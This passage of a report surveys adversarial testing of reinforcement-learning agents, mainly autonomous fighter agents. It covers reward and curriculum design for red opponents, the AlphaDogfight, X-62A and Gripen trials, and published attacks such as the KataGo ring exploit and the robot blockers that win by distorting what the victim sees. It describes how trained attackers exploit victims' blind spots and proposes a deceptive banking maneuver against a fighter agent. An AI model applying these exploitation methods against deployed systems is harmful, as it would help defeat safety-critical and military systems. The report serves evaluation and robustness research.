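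If red gets a reward of 1 for each kill with its gun, the head-on attack is best, even though both aircraft go down in at least 35 percent of the fights. If red gets 1 whenever blue is lost for any reason, the descending turns are better, because blue is lost in 80 percent of those fights, compared with 70 percent for the head-on attack. If red gets 1 for surviving, it flies away and survives 98 percent of the time. Depending only on the reward, the testers would report that blue is weak in head-on attacks, that blue loses track of its height, or that they had found nothing wrong.

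Pope and colleagues saw the effect in two agents that shared a network design and a set of starting positions. One received more reward for shots at close range. It often attacked from the side or head-on, which did the most damage but left it open to counterattack. The other received the same reward for near and far shots, and learned to hold a firing position even when the damage was small.

Greco's zero-sum reward strongly favors forcing the opponent out of the permitted altitude band, between 1,000 and 10,000 meters. If one aircraft leaves the band, its opponent receives a reward of 5,000. Apart from the bonus for a kill, good flying earns at most 1 per step, so driving blue out of the band is worth at least 5,000 steps of perfect positioning. If both aircraft shoot each other down simultaneously, both get 0. Under the individual rewards, an agent gains nothing when its opponent crashes.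 It loses 5,000 if it crashes itself and earns only 250 for destroying the enemy, so it has little reason to chase blue toward the ground.

One red agent is seldom enough. Testers can train several with different rewards and compare the failures each one exposes. They also need to record each agent's reward with its results, because finding no weakness means little if the agent was earning its reward by running away.

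### Curricula

A curriculum starts red on easier versions of the task and makes them harder as red improves. Red might begin a few hundred meters behind blue, where it only has to learn to aim, and later start from neutral positions. Pope and colleagues used this idea for their two shooting agents, which always began training with one aircraft in the other's firing zone. Their overall training progressed from scripted opponents to self-play, according to Pierron and Lahire.

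The opponents used in training can also get harder in stages. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) starts its pool of opponents with a rule-based expert and adds learned policies as training advances, in fights between teams beyond visual range. When the target is one frozen system, testers could first train red against earlier, weaker versions of blue. The last stage has to use the real blue agent and realistic starting positions, because a failure that occurs only when red starts on blue's tail may not matter much.

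Greco used no curriculum, to see what would emerge from the reward alone, and suggests stronger curricula as a possible improvement. But a curriculum has a drawback for red-teaming because, like shaping, it leads red toward the kind of fight the designers had in mind. An agent that has first learned orthodox gunnery may never try the odd maneuver that would have confused blue.

### Training time and hardware

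Published training times for air combat range from hours to weeks. The Lockheed Martin agent's three basic policies took nearly a month to train on a server with 64 processors, eight graphics processors and 488 gigabytes of memory. The network that chose between them took up to another week. Pierron and Lahire also cite a system by Bae and colleagues that needed 18 to 21 days for each type of agent. Other groups have trained on ordinary desktop hardware. Kong and colleagues, for example, used a single consumer graphics card to train agents that fought in teams.

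Pope and colleagues found that their eight GPUs were not the bottleneck. GPUs train neural networks quickly because they perform many similar calculations at once. A flight model such as JSBSim runs on CPUs and must compute the forces on the aircraft and update its motion before it can begin the next step. Even a fairly simple F-16 model, like the one Search uses, has 13 equations to solve at every step. Adding GPUs therefore doesn't speed up a single fight.

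Developers can run many fights in parallel, but *Adversarial Policies* reports diminishing returns beyond eight simultaneous simulations. Each added aircraft, sensor or missile increases the computation at every step, and blue's own network has to run as well.

Training time matters because red is trained against one version of blue. If the developers update blue every two weeks and red takes three weeks to train, the results are out of date before they arrive. Testers can start from the previous red agent instead of an untrained one, which should save time but may keep the search close to the old weakness. White-box access would help more if the saving in the football experiment held for flight, cutting the three weeks to about two days.

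### Keeping red plausible

Without limits, red will use any ability the simulator allows. Testers can keep red plausible by restricting its speed, acceleration, sensors and ammunition, based on the same intelligence estimates used for scripted threats. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, for example, an aircraft does damage whenever its opponent is in the cone, with no limit on ammunition. At 2,750 feet, the gun removes a tenth of blue's health per second. If testers limited red to five seconds of fire, it could remove only half of blue's health from that distance and would have to come closer to win.

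A limit is more reliable as a rule of the simulation than as a penalty in the reward. Greco's individual reward deducts at most 0.4 per step for flying upside down but adds 30 for a hit, so an agent will fly inverted if that helps it shoot. Greco enforces limits on the controls with a filter between the agent and the aircraft, so the agent can't break them to earn a higher reward. The filter restricts how fast each control can move and keeps the throttle between 40 and 90 percent. These limits are meant to keep training stable, but a red fighter that can never use full throttle might miss a weakness that a real enemy would find.

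Rules can also prevent whole classes of attack. In two of the contests in *Adversarial Policies*, the attackers won without standing up. In the humanoid sumo contest, where a fall means defeat, they instead learned to kneel in a stable position.

Sensor limits are harder to set because much about military radar is secret, but even rough limits keep red from reacting to things it could not know. In one simulator Pierron and Lahire describe, each aircraft's radar reaches 20 nautical miles within a restricted cone, and aircraft can communicate with teammates only within 6,000 feet.

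The reward should reflect how much loss the enemy will accept. Suppose red receives a reward of 1 when blue is lost and a penalty of *c* when red is lost. With the figures in the table, the descending turns have an expected reward of 0.80 − 0.30*c*, and flying away has one of −0.02*c*. Red therefore attacks when *c* is below about 2.9 and flees when it is higher. A cheap drone might have a *c* near zero, and a crewed fighter a much higher one. Nobody knows the right value for a foreign air force, so it makes sense to train red at several values and see which of blue's failures appear at each.

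## How have learned opponents been used in air-combat trials?

In published air-combat trials, learned opponents have mostly served as training partners and benchmarks. The best-documented case is the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, which took place entirely in simulation. Later trials put the blue agent in a real aircraft, usually against a simulated enemy or a human pilot.

### The enemies APL built

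DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials as a low-risk first step toward Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger program that uses dogfighting to build trust in autonomous combat systems. According to DeMay and colleagues, DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight, whether companies outside the traditional defense industry would contribute ideas, and whether a competition would speed up development. None of these questions was about how an enemy might beat the resulting agents.

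The eight teams ranged from Lockheed Martin, a large defense contractor, to Heron Systems and PhysicsAI, which were not traditional Pentagon partners. The others were Aurora Flight Systems, EpiSci, Perspecta Labs, SoarTech and the Georgia Tech Research Institute. APL built four tiers of opponents for the teams. "Zombie", in the lowest tier, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. Agents in this tier didn't react to an opponent, and engineers used them to check that commands reached the simulated aircraft at the right rate.

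The second tier followed simple rules. One agent, Rosie, made small changes in height and speed at set times. Others reacted to the opponent through three nested control loops. The outer loop compared the two aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, then set a speed and a change of heading. For example, if the opponent was more than 10 miles away and at an angle of less than 60 degrees, the agent flew straight at it at full speed. The middle loop held the chosen heading, height and speed as targets, and the inner loop converted them into movements of the stick and throttle.

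In the third tier, a small state machine chose the strategy and passed it to the same control loops. One strategy was to force an overshoot, as in the earlier worked example. APL intended its state-machine agent, "BUD FSM", to represent a novice pilot. The top-tier agent, "AlphaMav0", represented an expert pilot and learned by self-play, without human input.

The simple tiers were still useful once AlphaMav0 existed. An agent that has practiced only against skilled opponents can fail against a passive one, as some of the interceptor drones did when their target hovered. A team could use Zombie to check that its agent would still catch a passive aircraft.

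### How the Coliseum trained AlphaMav0

APL's Coliseum software managed a repository of past agents and ran their fights faster than real time. Each time the newest agent reached the win ratio required to join the repository, the Coliseum also moved the curriculum one step closer to the full dogfight. DeMay and colleagues write that a well-designed curriculum can remove the need for reward shaping.

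The Coliseum picked opponents at random but favored the stronger ones. It estimated their strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The aim was to give the newest agent varied opponents of similar skill, so that it would keep improving without overfitting to one of them.

This method can neglect an opponent that is weak overall but dangerous to the learner. Suppose version 3 has a diving attack that beats version 9 but loses to versions 4 through 8. Those losses give version 3 a low rating, so version 9 seldom meets it and has little chance to learn a defense. The drone pools described earlier avoid this problem because they weight each opponent by the learner's own results against it.

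The blue teams could study APL's red agents by practicing against them before the scored rounds, whereas in a search for failures, red studies blue. AlphaMav0 learned by fighting its own earlier versions, so it did not target any particular team's weaknesses.

Lockheed Martin's agent shows how such practice could have affected the scores. The agent used a network to switch between three maneuvering policies, and Pope and colleagues found that this network learned a different strategy for each opponent in training. It used the policies in very different proportions against a copy of itself than against an agent that maneuvered at random.

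### Results of the AlphaDogfight Trials

The teams' agents fought APL's agents at two events, in November 2019 and January 2020. When the pandemic delayed the finals, APL added an online event in May 2020 where the teams' agents fought each other. The finals were also held online, on August 18–20.

On the first day of the finals, all eight teams faced APL's agents. On the second, each team played every other team in a match of 20 fights. The top four reached the semifinals, where Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2 and Heron Systems beat Aurora by 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. If the two finalists had been equally good, Heron would have had about a 0.6% chance of winning at least 16 of 20 decisive fights.

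Heron won mainly with accurate head-on gun attacks, a tactic that the simulator's rules favored. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7 percent more shots, but they did less damage on average because it fired from farther away. Under the simulator's damage formula, the gun removes 88 percent of an opponent's health per second at 800 feet and 40 percent at 2,000 feet.

The score makes the fights look more one-sided than they were. Pope and colleagues report that Heron's agent usually won the first nose-to-nose exchange, but with very little health left. When Lockheed Martin's agent survived that exchange, it got into a commanding attacking position.

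Heron's agent then faced an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. He wore a virtual-reality headset with displays designed to match the information the agent received. An icon pointed toward the agent when it was out of sight, and his whole view flashed red when the agent's gun was aimed at him. They fought five times from neutral starting positions at different altitudes.

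The agent won all five fights. In the first four, it won quickly at the merge, when the two aircraft meet and pass each other. Banger used tactics in those fights like the ones F-16 pilots learn for dogfights. In the fifth, he maneuvered sharply out of the plane of the turn, survived the early merges, and lasted longer before he lost.

Five fights are too few to measure the difference between the agent and the pilot precisely. An equally good pilot would lose five in a row about once in 32 attempts. Pope and colleagues write that four agents won their matches against the pilot, including their own, which, like Heron's, won 5 to 0. DeMay and colleagues caution that the agents had some unrealistic advantages, such as perfect information about both aircraft.

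The final and the match against Banger suggest that Heron's agent may have been weaker after the first pass. Lockheed Martin's agent did well when it survived that pass, and Banger lasted longest when he wasn't hit during it. But Banger had only five fights to look for a weakness, while a learned opponent could have had many thousands.

### Simulated enemies for a real F-16

ACE was supposed to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the program skipped the drones and saved a year or more by using the X-62A, a research F-16 also known as VISTA. In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL flew different agents on the aircraft, with a safety pilot aboard.

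The Air Force Research Laboratory, or AFRL, counted 12 flight tests that month, including some from its own separate program. ACE's agents flew dogfights against "constructive AI red-team agents". In military simulation, "constructive" means that the computer simulates both the aircraft and its pilot, so the real X-62A was maneuvering against a simulated aircraft. AFRL's own agents flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range, also against a simulated adversary.

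A simulated enemy can't collide with the aircraft under test, and testers can replace it without landing. ACE's program manager said each flight included many tests, which varied the starting conditions, simulated adversaries and simulated weapons. Engineers could switch the blue agent in minutes, and AFRL's team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

However, flights like these test only the X-62A's side of the simulation against reality. Wind and engine lag affect the X-62A, while red still flies exactly as its flight model predicts. If that model lets red turn slightly too tightly, red keeps that advantage in every fight. DARPA reported no major problems. It noted "some differences" from the simulated results but did not specify what they were.

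Neither agency said who built the red agents or whether those agents had learned their behavior. The phrase "AI red-team agents" could mean anything from a state machine to a policy trained against one blue agent. The testers flew several developers' agents against a range of adversaries, so the flights look more like a benchmark than a search for failures.

### A human enemy in a second F-16

In 2023 the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes these flights as the first dogfights between an AI agent and a human in real aircraft. The team began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

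The published results are mostly about safety. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Kohler gives no scores and doesn't say which tactics worked. The Test Pilot School's chief test pilot said the dogfights were meant to start testing autonomous systems in the air, and that the lessons would apply to other tasks.

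A human opponent can notice an agent's habits and try to exploit them, but gets few chances. Safety also limits what a live opponent can try. No test pilot would fly straight at the agent thousands of times to see which way it turns, but a learned opponent could do this in simulation.

### Centaur and combat beyond visual range

A Swedish project began with combat beyond visual range. Its agent, Centaur, came from the German company Helsing and learned by self-play in simulation. Helsing (2025) claims that Centaur gains decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours. In TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), a Helsing vice president said that Centaur had around 50 "pilot years" of experience by the third test flight.

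That figure could mean about 438,000 hours if it counts fifty years of continuous flight, or only 10,000 if a pilot year is the 200 hours that a working pilot might fly in a year. Even 10,000 hours is almost eight times what the Norwegian wingman needed to learn to hold formation, although the tasks and training methods differ too much for a close comparison.

Saab (2025) announced three flights with Centaur in a Gripen E, the first on May 28. By the third, on June 3, Centaur was flying against a Gripen D with a human crew. Centaur controlled the Gripen E using data from its onboard sensors and cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. An early-warning aircraft gave both sides additional target data.

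Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* says the first two flights were conducted "via a simulator", while Saab and Helsing describe flights in the real aircraft. Both descriptions could be partly right if the real Gripen E flew against simulated targets.

The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the two aircraft. In some engagements they also cut off the data from command and control to see how well Centaur managed without it. They were trying to find Centaur's limits, but people chose the conditions in advance. A learned opponent would have used the results of earlier fights to decide what to try next.

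Saab's main goal was to show how quickly it could put an agent into an aircraft. Nilsson (2025), who heads Saab's advanced aircraft programs, said in a presentation that October that the aim was to develop an agent, integrate it with the Gripen's simulators and fly it in an ordinary production aircraft, all within six months. The companies met that schedule. It is less clear how well Centaur fights. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" in controlling the aircraft during complex missions, and a Saab test pilot said a human could no longer be sure of beating an AI-supported opponent, but neither gave a win rate.

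### Real sensors and modified F-16s

American testers have since given an AI agent real sensor data about its target. In April 2026, in a test program called HAVE HEAT, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked another aircraft and passed the data to the agent. Kohler (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the next upgrade will add a radar.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights against a T-38 jet, which had a pilot according to AIN's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercept* (2026). An intercept meant that the AI agent flew the X-62A into a good tactical position. Lockheed Martin doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. It also doesn't report that the T-38 tried to evade the X-62A. The flights are evidence that the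 agent could use data from a real sensor, but little evidence of how it would handle an opponent trying to win.

The X-62A also flew missile-evasion tests in Have Remy, another project of Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School. In *Lockheed Martin Skunk Works tests tactical AI on X-62A VISTA*, Chomsky mentions the project as a recent example of the two organizations' work on tactical AI.

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program aims to extend this work to combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. It will use operational F-16s modified under the VENOM project, including the one an AI agent has been flying at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026) said in July that the modification lets software operate the flight controls and sensors without changes to the aircraft's core software.

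In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) described mock dogfights by AI-enabled systems as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Combat beyond visual range will be harder for learned opponents because some information is hidden and simulating more aircraft takes more computation. DARPA plans to test multiple agents in live flight under AIR, but its July announcement doesn't mention an opponent.

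### The missing search for failures

The table shows what each opponent was for. Where the developers did not state a purpose, the last column gives the use that best fits their description of the test.

| Trial | Opponent | Simulated or live | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight practice and scoring, 2019–2020 | APL's four tiers of agents | Simulated | Training partner and benchmark |
| AlphaDogfight matches between teams, 2020 | Other teams' agents | Simulated | Benchmark |
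| AlphaDogfight human match, 2020 | F-16 pilot in a headset | Simulated, with a human pilot | Benchmark |
| X-62A dogfights, 2022 | "AI red-team agents" | Simulated | Probably benchmark |
| X-62A beyond visual range, 2022 | Adversary of unknown type | Simulated | Probably benchmark |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | F-16 with a human pilot | Live | Benchmark |
| Centaur's training | Copies of Centaur | Simulated | Training partner |
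| Centaur's third flight, 2025 | Gripen D with a human crew | Live | Benchmark |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | T-38 with a human pilot | Live | Benchmark |
| VENOM F-16 flights, 2026 | None named | Unknown | Unknown |

Very little is public about the third use, the search for failures. None of these accounts describes developers freezing a combat agent, training an opponent to beat it and reporting the weaknesses the opponent found. The 2022 red-team agents may have served this purpose, but AFRL published too little about them to tell.

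Developers may well do such work in private. A list of the situations in which an autonomous fighter loses would be useful to an enemy, and a company has commercial reasons to keep it secret. Even for AlphaDogfight, which DARPA streamed on YouTube, APL's final report is marked "For Official Use Only". The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence about what air forces and their suppliers have tried, but it means outsiders cannot check how well these agents would withstand an opponent built to defeat them.

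AlphaDogfight had most of what such a test needs, including a fast simulator, software for training opponents and a winning agent that APL could have frozen. *Adversarial Policies* trained each attacker for 20 million steps, which is about 111 hours of simulated flight at 50 decisions per second. Air combat might need far more, judging by Lockheed Martin's long training time. A sensible first experiment would have rewarded red for surviving the first pass against Heron's agent and then winning. This would have tested whether the agent really was vulnerable after the first pass.

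## What weaknesses have learned opponents found in strong agents?

The best-documented searches for failures come from games and simulated robot contests, where learned opponents have beaten agents trained extensively by self-play. The winning opponents often played badly by ordinary standards. Some lay on the ground throughout the contest, and one that beat a superhuman Go program lost to a novice.

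### A blocker that never stands up

*Adversarial Policies* attacked robots that another research group had trained and released. These robots had practiced for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each robot observed the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

In a contest called "You Shall Not Pass", two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. A blocker trained through self-play won 47 percent of the time. The researchers then fixed the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker fell into contorted positions on the ground and never stood up or touched the runner. The runner fell over anyway, and the new blocker won 86 percent of the time.

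The attackers in a penalty shootout also stayed on the ground. The kneeling attacker in humanoid sumo had mixed results. One of its three victims fell over in 88 percent of their fights while trying to tackle it. The attacker beat the other two only 62 and 45 percent of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. Odd behavior seems to work less well when the rules penalize it, as they penalize falling in sumo.

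Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of the time in sumo and "You Shall Not Pass", so strange behavior alone does not explain the trained blocker's wins. The same kinds of opponents won 30 to 50 percent of the time in the penalty shootout, which makes the attacker's success there less striking.

The size of the effect varies between experiments. When Bui and colleagues ran the same method again in "You Shall Not Pass", the trained blocker won 56 percent of the time and the ordinary blocker 38 percent, a gain of 18 percentage points instead of 39.

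### Hiding the opponent from the victim

To find out why the runner fell, *Adversarial Policies* hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed value typical of the start of a contest. The blockers themselves didn't change.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that couldn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from self-play | 47% | 78% |
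| Trained to beat this runner | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against the ordinary blocker, as expected, but against the trained blocker it went from losing 86 percent of the time to winning 99 percent. The trained blocker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, since lying in a heap on the ground did almost nothing to stop a runner that couldn't see it. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average for having more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, but nothing ensured that the runner's network would do so.

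Bui and colleagues did the reverse, hiding the runner from the blocker. The ordinary blocker's win rate fell from 38 percent to 1 percent, while that of a blocker trained by the earlier method fell only from 56 percent to 48 percent. Most of the second blocker's success did not depend on watching the runner, so it was following something close to a fixed routine that happened to make this runner fall.

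### Outside familiar conditions

The usual explanation is that the attacker pushes the victim's network into conditions it rarely or never met in training. *Adversarial Policies* tested this by recording the activations, the values inside the victim's network, for 20,000 steps against each opponent. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the activations from fights against an ordinary opponent, then computed how likely the activations from other fights were under this model.

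The trained attackers produced the least likely activations, followed by opponents that moved at random. Ordinary opponents from other training runs produced activations almost as likely as those from the opponent used to fit the model, except in humanoid sumo, where they were as unlikely as those from random movement.

This supports the explanation but shows it is incomplete. A blocker that moved randomly was nearly as unfamiliar to the runner as the trained blocker, but it almost never won. Most unfamiliar situations are harmless, and training finds the few in which the victim's network produces a disastrous action.

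The researchers also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of the numbers the victim observes. They compared humanoid sumo, where the opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers, with sumo between four-legged robots, where they take up 15. The attackers did much worse against the four-legged robots. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over, and Bui and colleagues point out that it can easily force a draw by jumping to the ground, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the observations from the effect of the body.

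### The first attack on KataGo

The robots were not especially skilled, so their failures left open whether a strong agent would have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search that looks ahead through possible continuations. The amount of search before each move is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

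The researchers had gray-box access to KataGo's network, and their attacking program used it during search to predict KataGo's replies. In self-play, a program makes these predictions with its own network because its opponent is a copy of itself. The attacking program started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo, so the researchers began with an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacking program improved.

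The first attack made KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones in the areas KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and under the computer scoring rules the scattered stones kept those areas from counting as KataGo's. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, although its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent after its last move.

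This attack took 20.4 days of training on one graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the processor time used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo's network without search, but stopped working once KataGo searched for 32 visits. It also depended on the scoring rules, because human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. However, KataGo's play was a mistake under the rules it had trained on.

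### How the cyclic attack works on the board

Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The first attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the modified program, and this attacker found a different weakness that involves a ring of stones.

An expert player on the team analyzed one typical game in detail. The attacker began with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent. At move 20, the attacker started to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, meaning KataGo could capture it at any time. Elsewhere the attacker stayed near the edges and let KataGo dominate the center.

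From move 74, the attacker used its apparently dead stones as bait. KataGo surrounded them with stones that formed a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the attacker surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with one move that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, and after move 189 it had lost the ring and the game.

In most of the games the attacker won, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge groups that form a ring, which are rare in normal play. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, with and without a closed ring. The network's activations were similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the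 26th, which helps locate the error but doesn't fully explain it.

Searching further ahead made KataGo harder to beat, but not safe:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures could easily be off by ten percentage points because they come from only 50 games each. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also let KataGo search for a billion visits in five positions it had lost from, and it chose a losing move in all five.

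The ring attack took far more computing than the passing attack. It used 2,223 days on one graphics processor, or about six years, which is 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker still did not become a good Go player. The researchers let the public play against it on a Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

### Transfer to other programs and to people

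Without further training, the attacker also won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People were much better at transferring the attack. The team's expert studied the attacker's games and then played the ring strategy without computer help, winning 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that other people had set up. That program was the strongest available on its server. The expert also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy against several programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

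The attacking program did worse because it kept predicting KataGo's replies while playing a different opponent, whereas the expert understood the plan and could adapt it. This is a reason for red teams to have people study the fights that a learned opponent wins instead of only counting them.

The ring attack was hard to find through ordinary use and hard to replace with a simple script. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and analyzed games with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. They also wrote scripted attacks based on what their programs did. One script played random moves around the edge of the board and won 45 percent of its games as white against KataGo without search, but no script worked well once KataGo searched for four visits or more.

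These results apply to the versions the researchers attacked. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training, which made it resistant to the original attacker, though not to a retrained one. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2023, so the win rates are weak evidence about today's KataGo. The robots were also fixed networks, released in 2018.

### Why self-play leaves such gaps

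In practice, self-play stops long before agents reach equilibrium, the point at which opponents could no longer exploit them. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which applies adversarial policies to teams with partial information, identifies this as the fundamental reason such policies exist.

The theory predicts that gaps will exist but not where. They are likely in situations that almost never come up in self-play. Suppose a ring forms in one of every 10,000 training games, and the network mishandles it and loses every time. Fixing the error would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the training signal for fixing it is weak. But an opponent that can force a ring in every game would almost always win by exploiting the same error.

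Self-play also pits an agent against opponents that share its errors. If KataGo's network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, the opposing copy makes the same error and does not attack the ring. The error then causes no losses, so training does not correct it. An attacker trained from random weights does not start with the same error.

More self-play can change an agent's weaknesses without removing them. An attacker trained against the strongest KataGo network also did well against a version from partway through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. Attacks that worked on the early version did not work on the later ones. Testers may therefore need to run a new search on a new version of blue, even if the old red agent no longer beats it.

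Trained exploiters also beat the fighting-game agents in *FightLadder*, about as reliably as the attackers beat KataGo at Go. The researchers had people look for weaknesses in those agents too, and concluded from both tests that it is hard to use existing methods to produce agents that opponents can't exploit.

### Predicting the victim and acting through bystanders

Later work has made these attacks stronger. Bui and colleagues compared their attacker, which relies on an imitator of the victim, with two others. One uses the method from *Adversarial Policies*, and the other uses an intermediate method that rewards the attacker for lowering the victim's score as well as raising its own. The table shows how often each opponent won outright in 1,000 games.

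| Contest | Ordinary opponent | *Adversarial Policies* method | Intermediate method | With imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shootout | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| "You Shall Not Pass" | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Humanoid sumo | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Four-legged sumo | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator doubled the attacker's win rate in humanoid sumo, helped somewhat in the penalty shootout, and made no real difference in "You Shall Not Pass". In four-legged sumo, all three kinds of attacker won less often than an ordinary opponent because they had learned to play for draws. The attacker with the imitator won or drew 80 percent of the games there, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary opponent.

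All of these attackers fight the victim directly. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders instead. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, they added soldiers that belonged to neither army and trained only those soldiers, rewarding them when the victims suffered damage or fell behind in their task. Because the bystanders saw only part of the battlefield, a second network learned to estimate the reward at each step from what they could see and from the final result.

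In a battle between two teams of eight soldiers, the victims' win rate fell from 95 percent to 8 percent. With larger, mixed teams, it fell from 96 percent to zero. Peng and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulator, where a car's success rate at an intersection fell from 72 to 28 percent. Three hostile cars faced one victim there, so they may have blocked its way as well as misled it. This matters to testers because a blocked road isn't a fault in the car's software.

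*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) argues that methods of this kind need too much practice because they explore mainly by making small random changes to their actions. An attacker that explores this way may never try the long sequence of moves that a trap like the ring requires.

### Published attacks on air-combat agents

The published air-combat trials do not include a search for failures, and there appears to be none in the wider research literature either. The closest studies lack either a learned agent as the victim or an attack targeted at it.

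In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024), a learned agent fought simulated dogfights against a decision tree of hand-written rules. The researchers then tested the agent from 400 random starting positions against eight versions of the tree, which they made by switching three behaviors on and off, including a "height protection" rule. The agent came out ahead against every version, but did much worse against some than others. Height protection made the most difference, and the paper concludes that the agent had learned to use this rule to defeat its opponent. The agent did therefore find a weakness in an air-combat opponent, but that opponent was scripted.

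*Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) simulated F-16s in JSBSim with short-range missiles, guns and countermeasures. In the hardest of its three scenarios, the learned agents under test faced a learned pursuer adapted from earlier work. The pursuer served as a benchmark, since it hadn't been trained against those agents.

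### What may carry over to combat

We can therefore only infer whether learned air-combat agents have weaknesses like KataGo's. The main reason to expect them is that developers train these agents in much the same way. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drone pursuit, describes self-play as the dominant way to produce stronger opponents in aerial tasks, from air combat to drone sports. Helsing's Centaur also learned by self-play, and nothing published about it rules out a similar weakness.

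An aircraft has fewer ways than a humanoid robot to show its opponent something unusual. Greco's agents received 20 numbers about the enemy, but many of these are linked because an aircraft's speed, attitude and path can't vary independently for long. Combat beyond visual range probably gives red more options, because blue has to interpret radar tracks, missiles and possibly decoys from several aircraft.

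The risk red takes by behaving oddly also matters. A dogfight resembles humanoid sumo, because a red aircraft that flies badly in front of blue's gun will probably lose. A mission in which blue has to reach a target before its fuel runs out is closer to "You Shall Not Pass". Red wins that mission if blue fails for any reason, so it can use tactics that would be hopeless in a duel. Testers who simulate only duels could miss these tactics.

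For example, a blue agent trained by self-play might learn to treat a bank as a sign of a coming turn, because aircraft normally bank before they turn. Red could then bank while using its rudder to fly straight, and blue would mistakenly turn to follow it. Testers could check for this by repeating the robot experiment with red's bank angle fixed at zero in blue's observations. If blue then did better against this red agent but worse against ordinary ones, red was probably winning through the false signal.

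A real enemy would find such an attack harder to develop. Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo's network and could play against it as often as they liked, while an air force would try to keep its software out of enemy hands. An enemy might train against a similar system instead, but the Go attacks lost most of their effectiveness when used unchanged against other programs. The human players' success suggests that the idea behind an attack can spread more easily than the trained opponent. If an enemy learned from a captured drone that blue misreads a certain maneuver, it could teach that maneuver to its pilots, and every aircraft running the same software would be vulnerable.

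## Can a system be trained until no learned opponent beats it?

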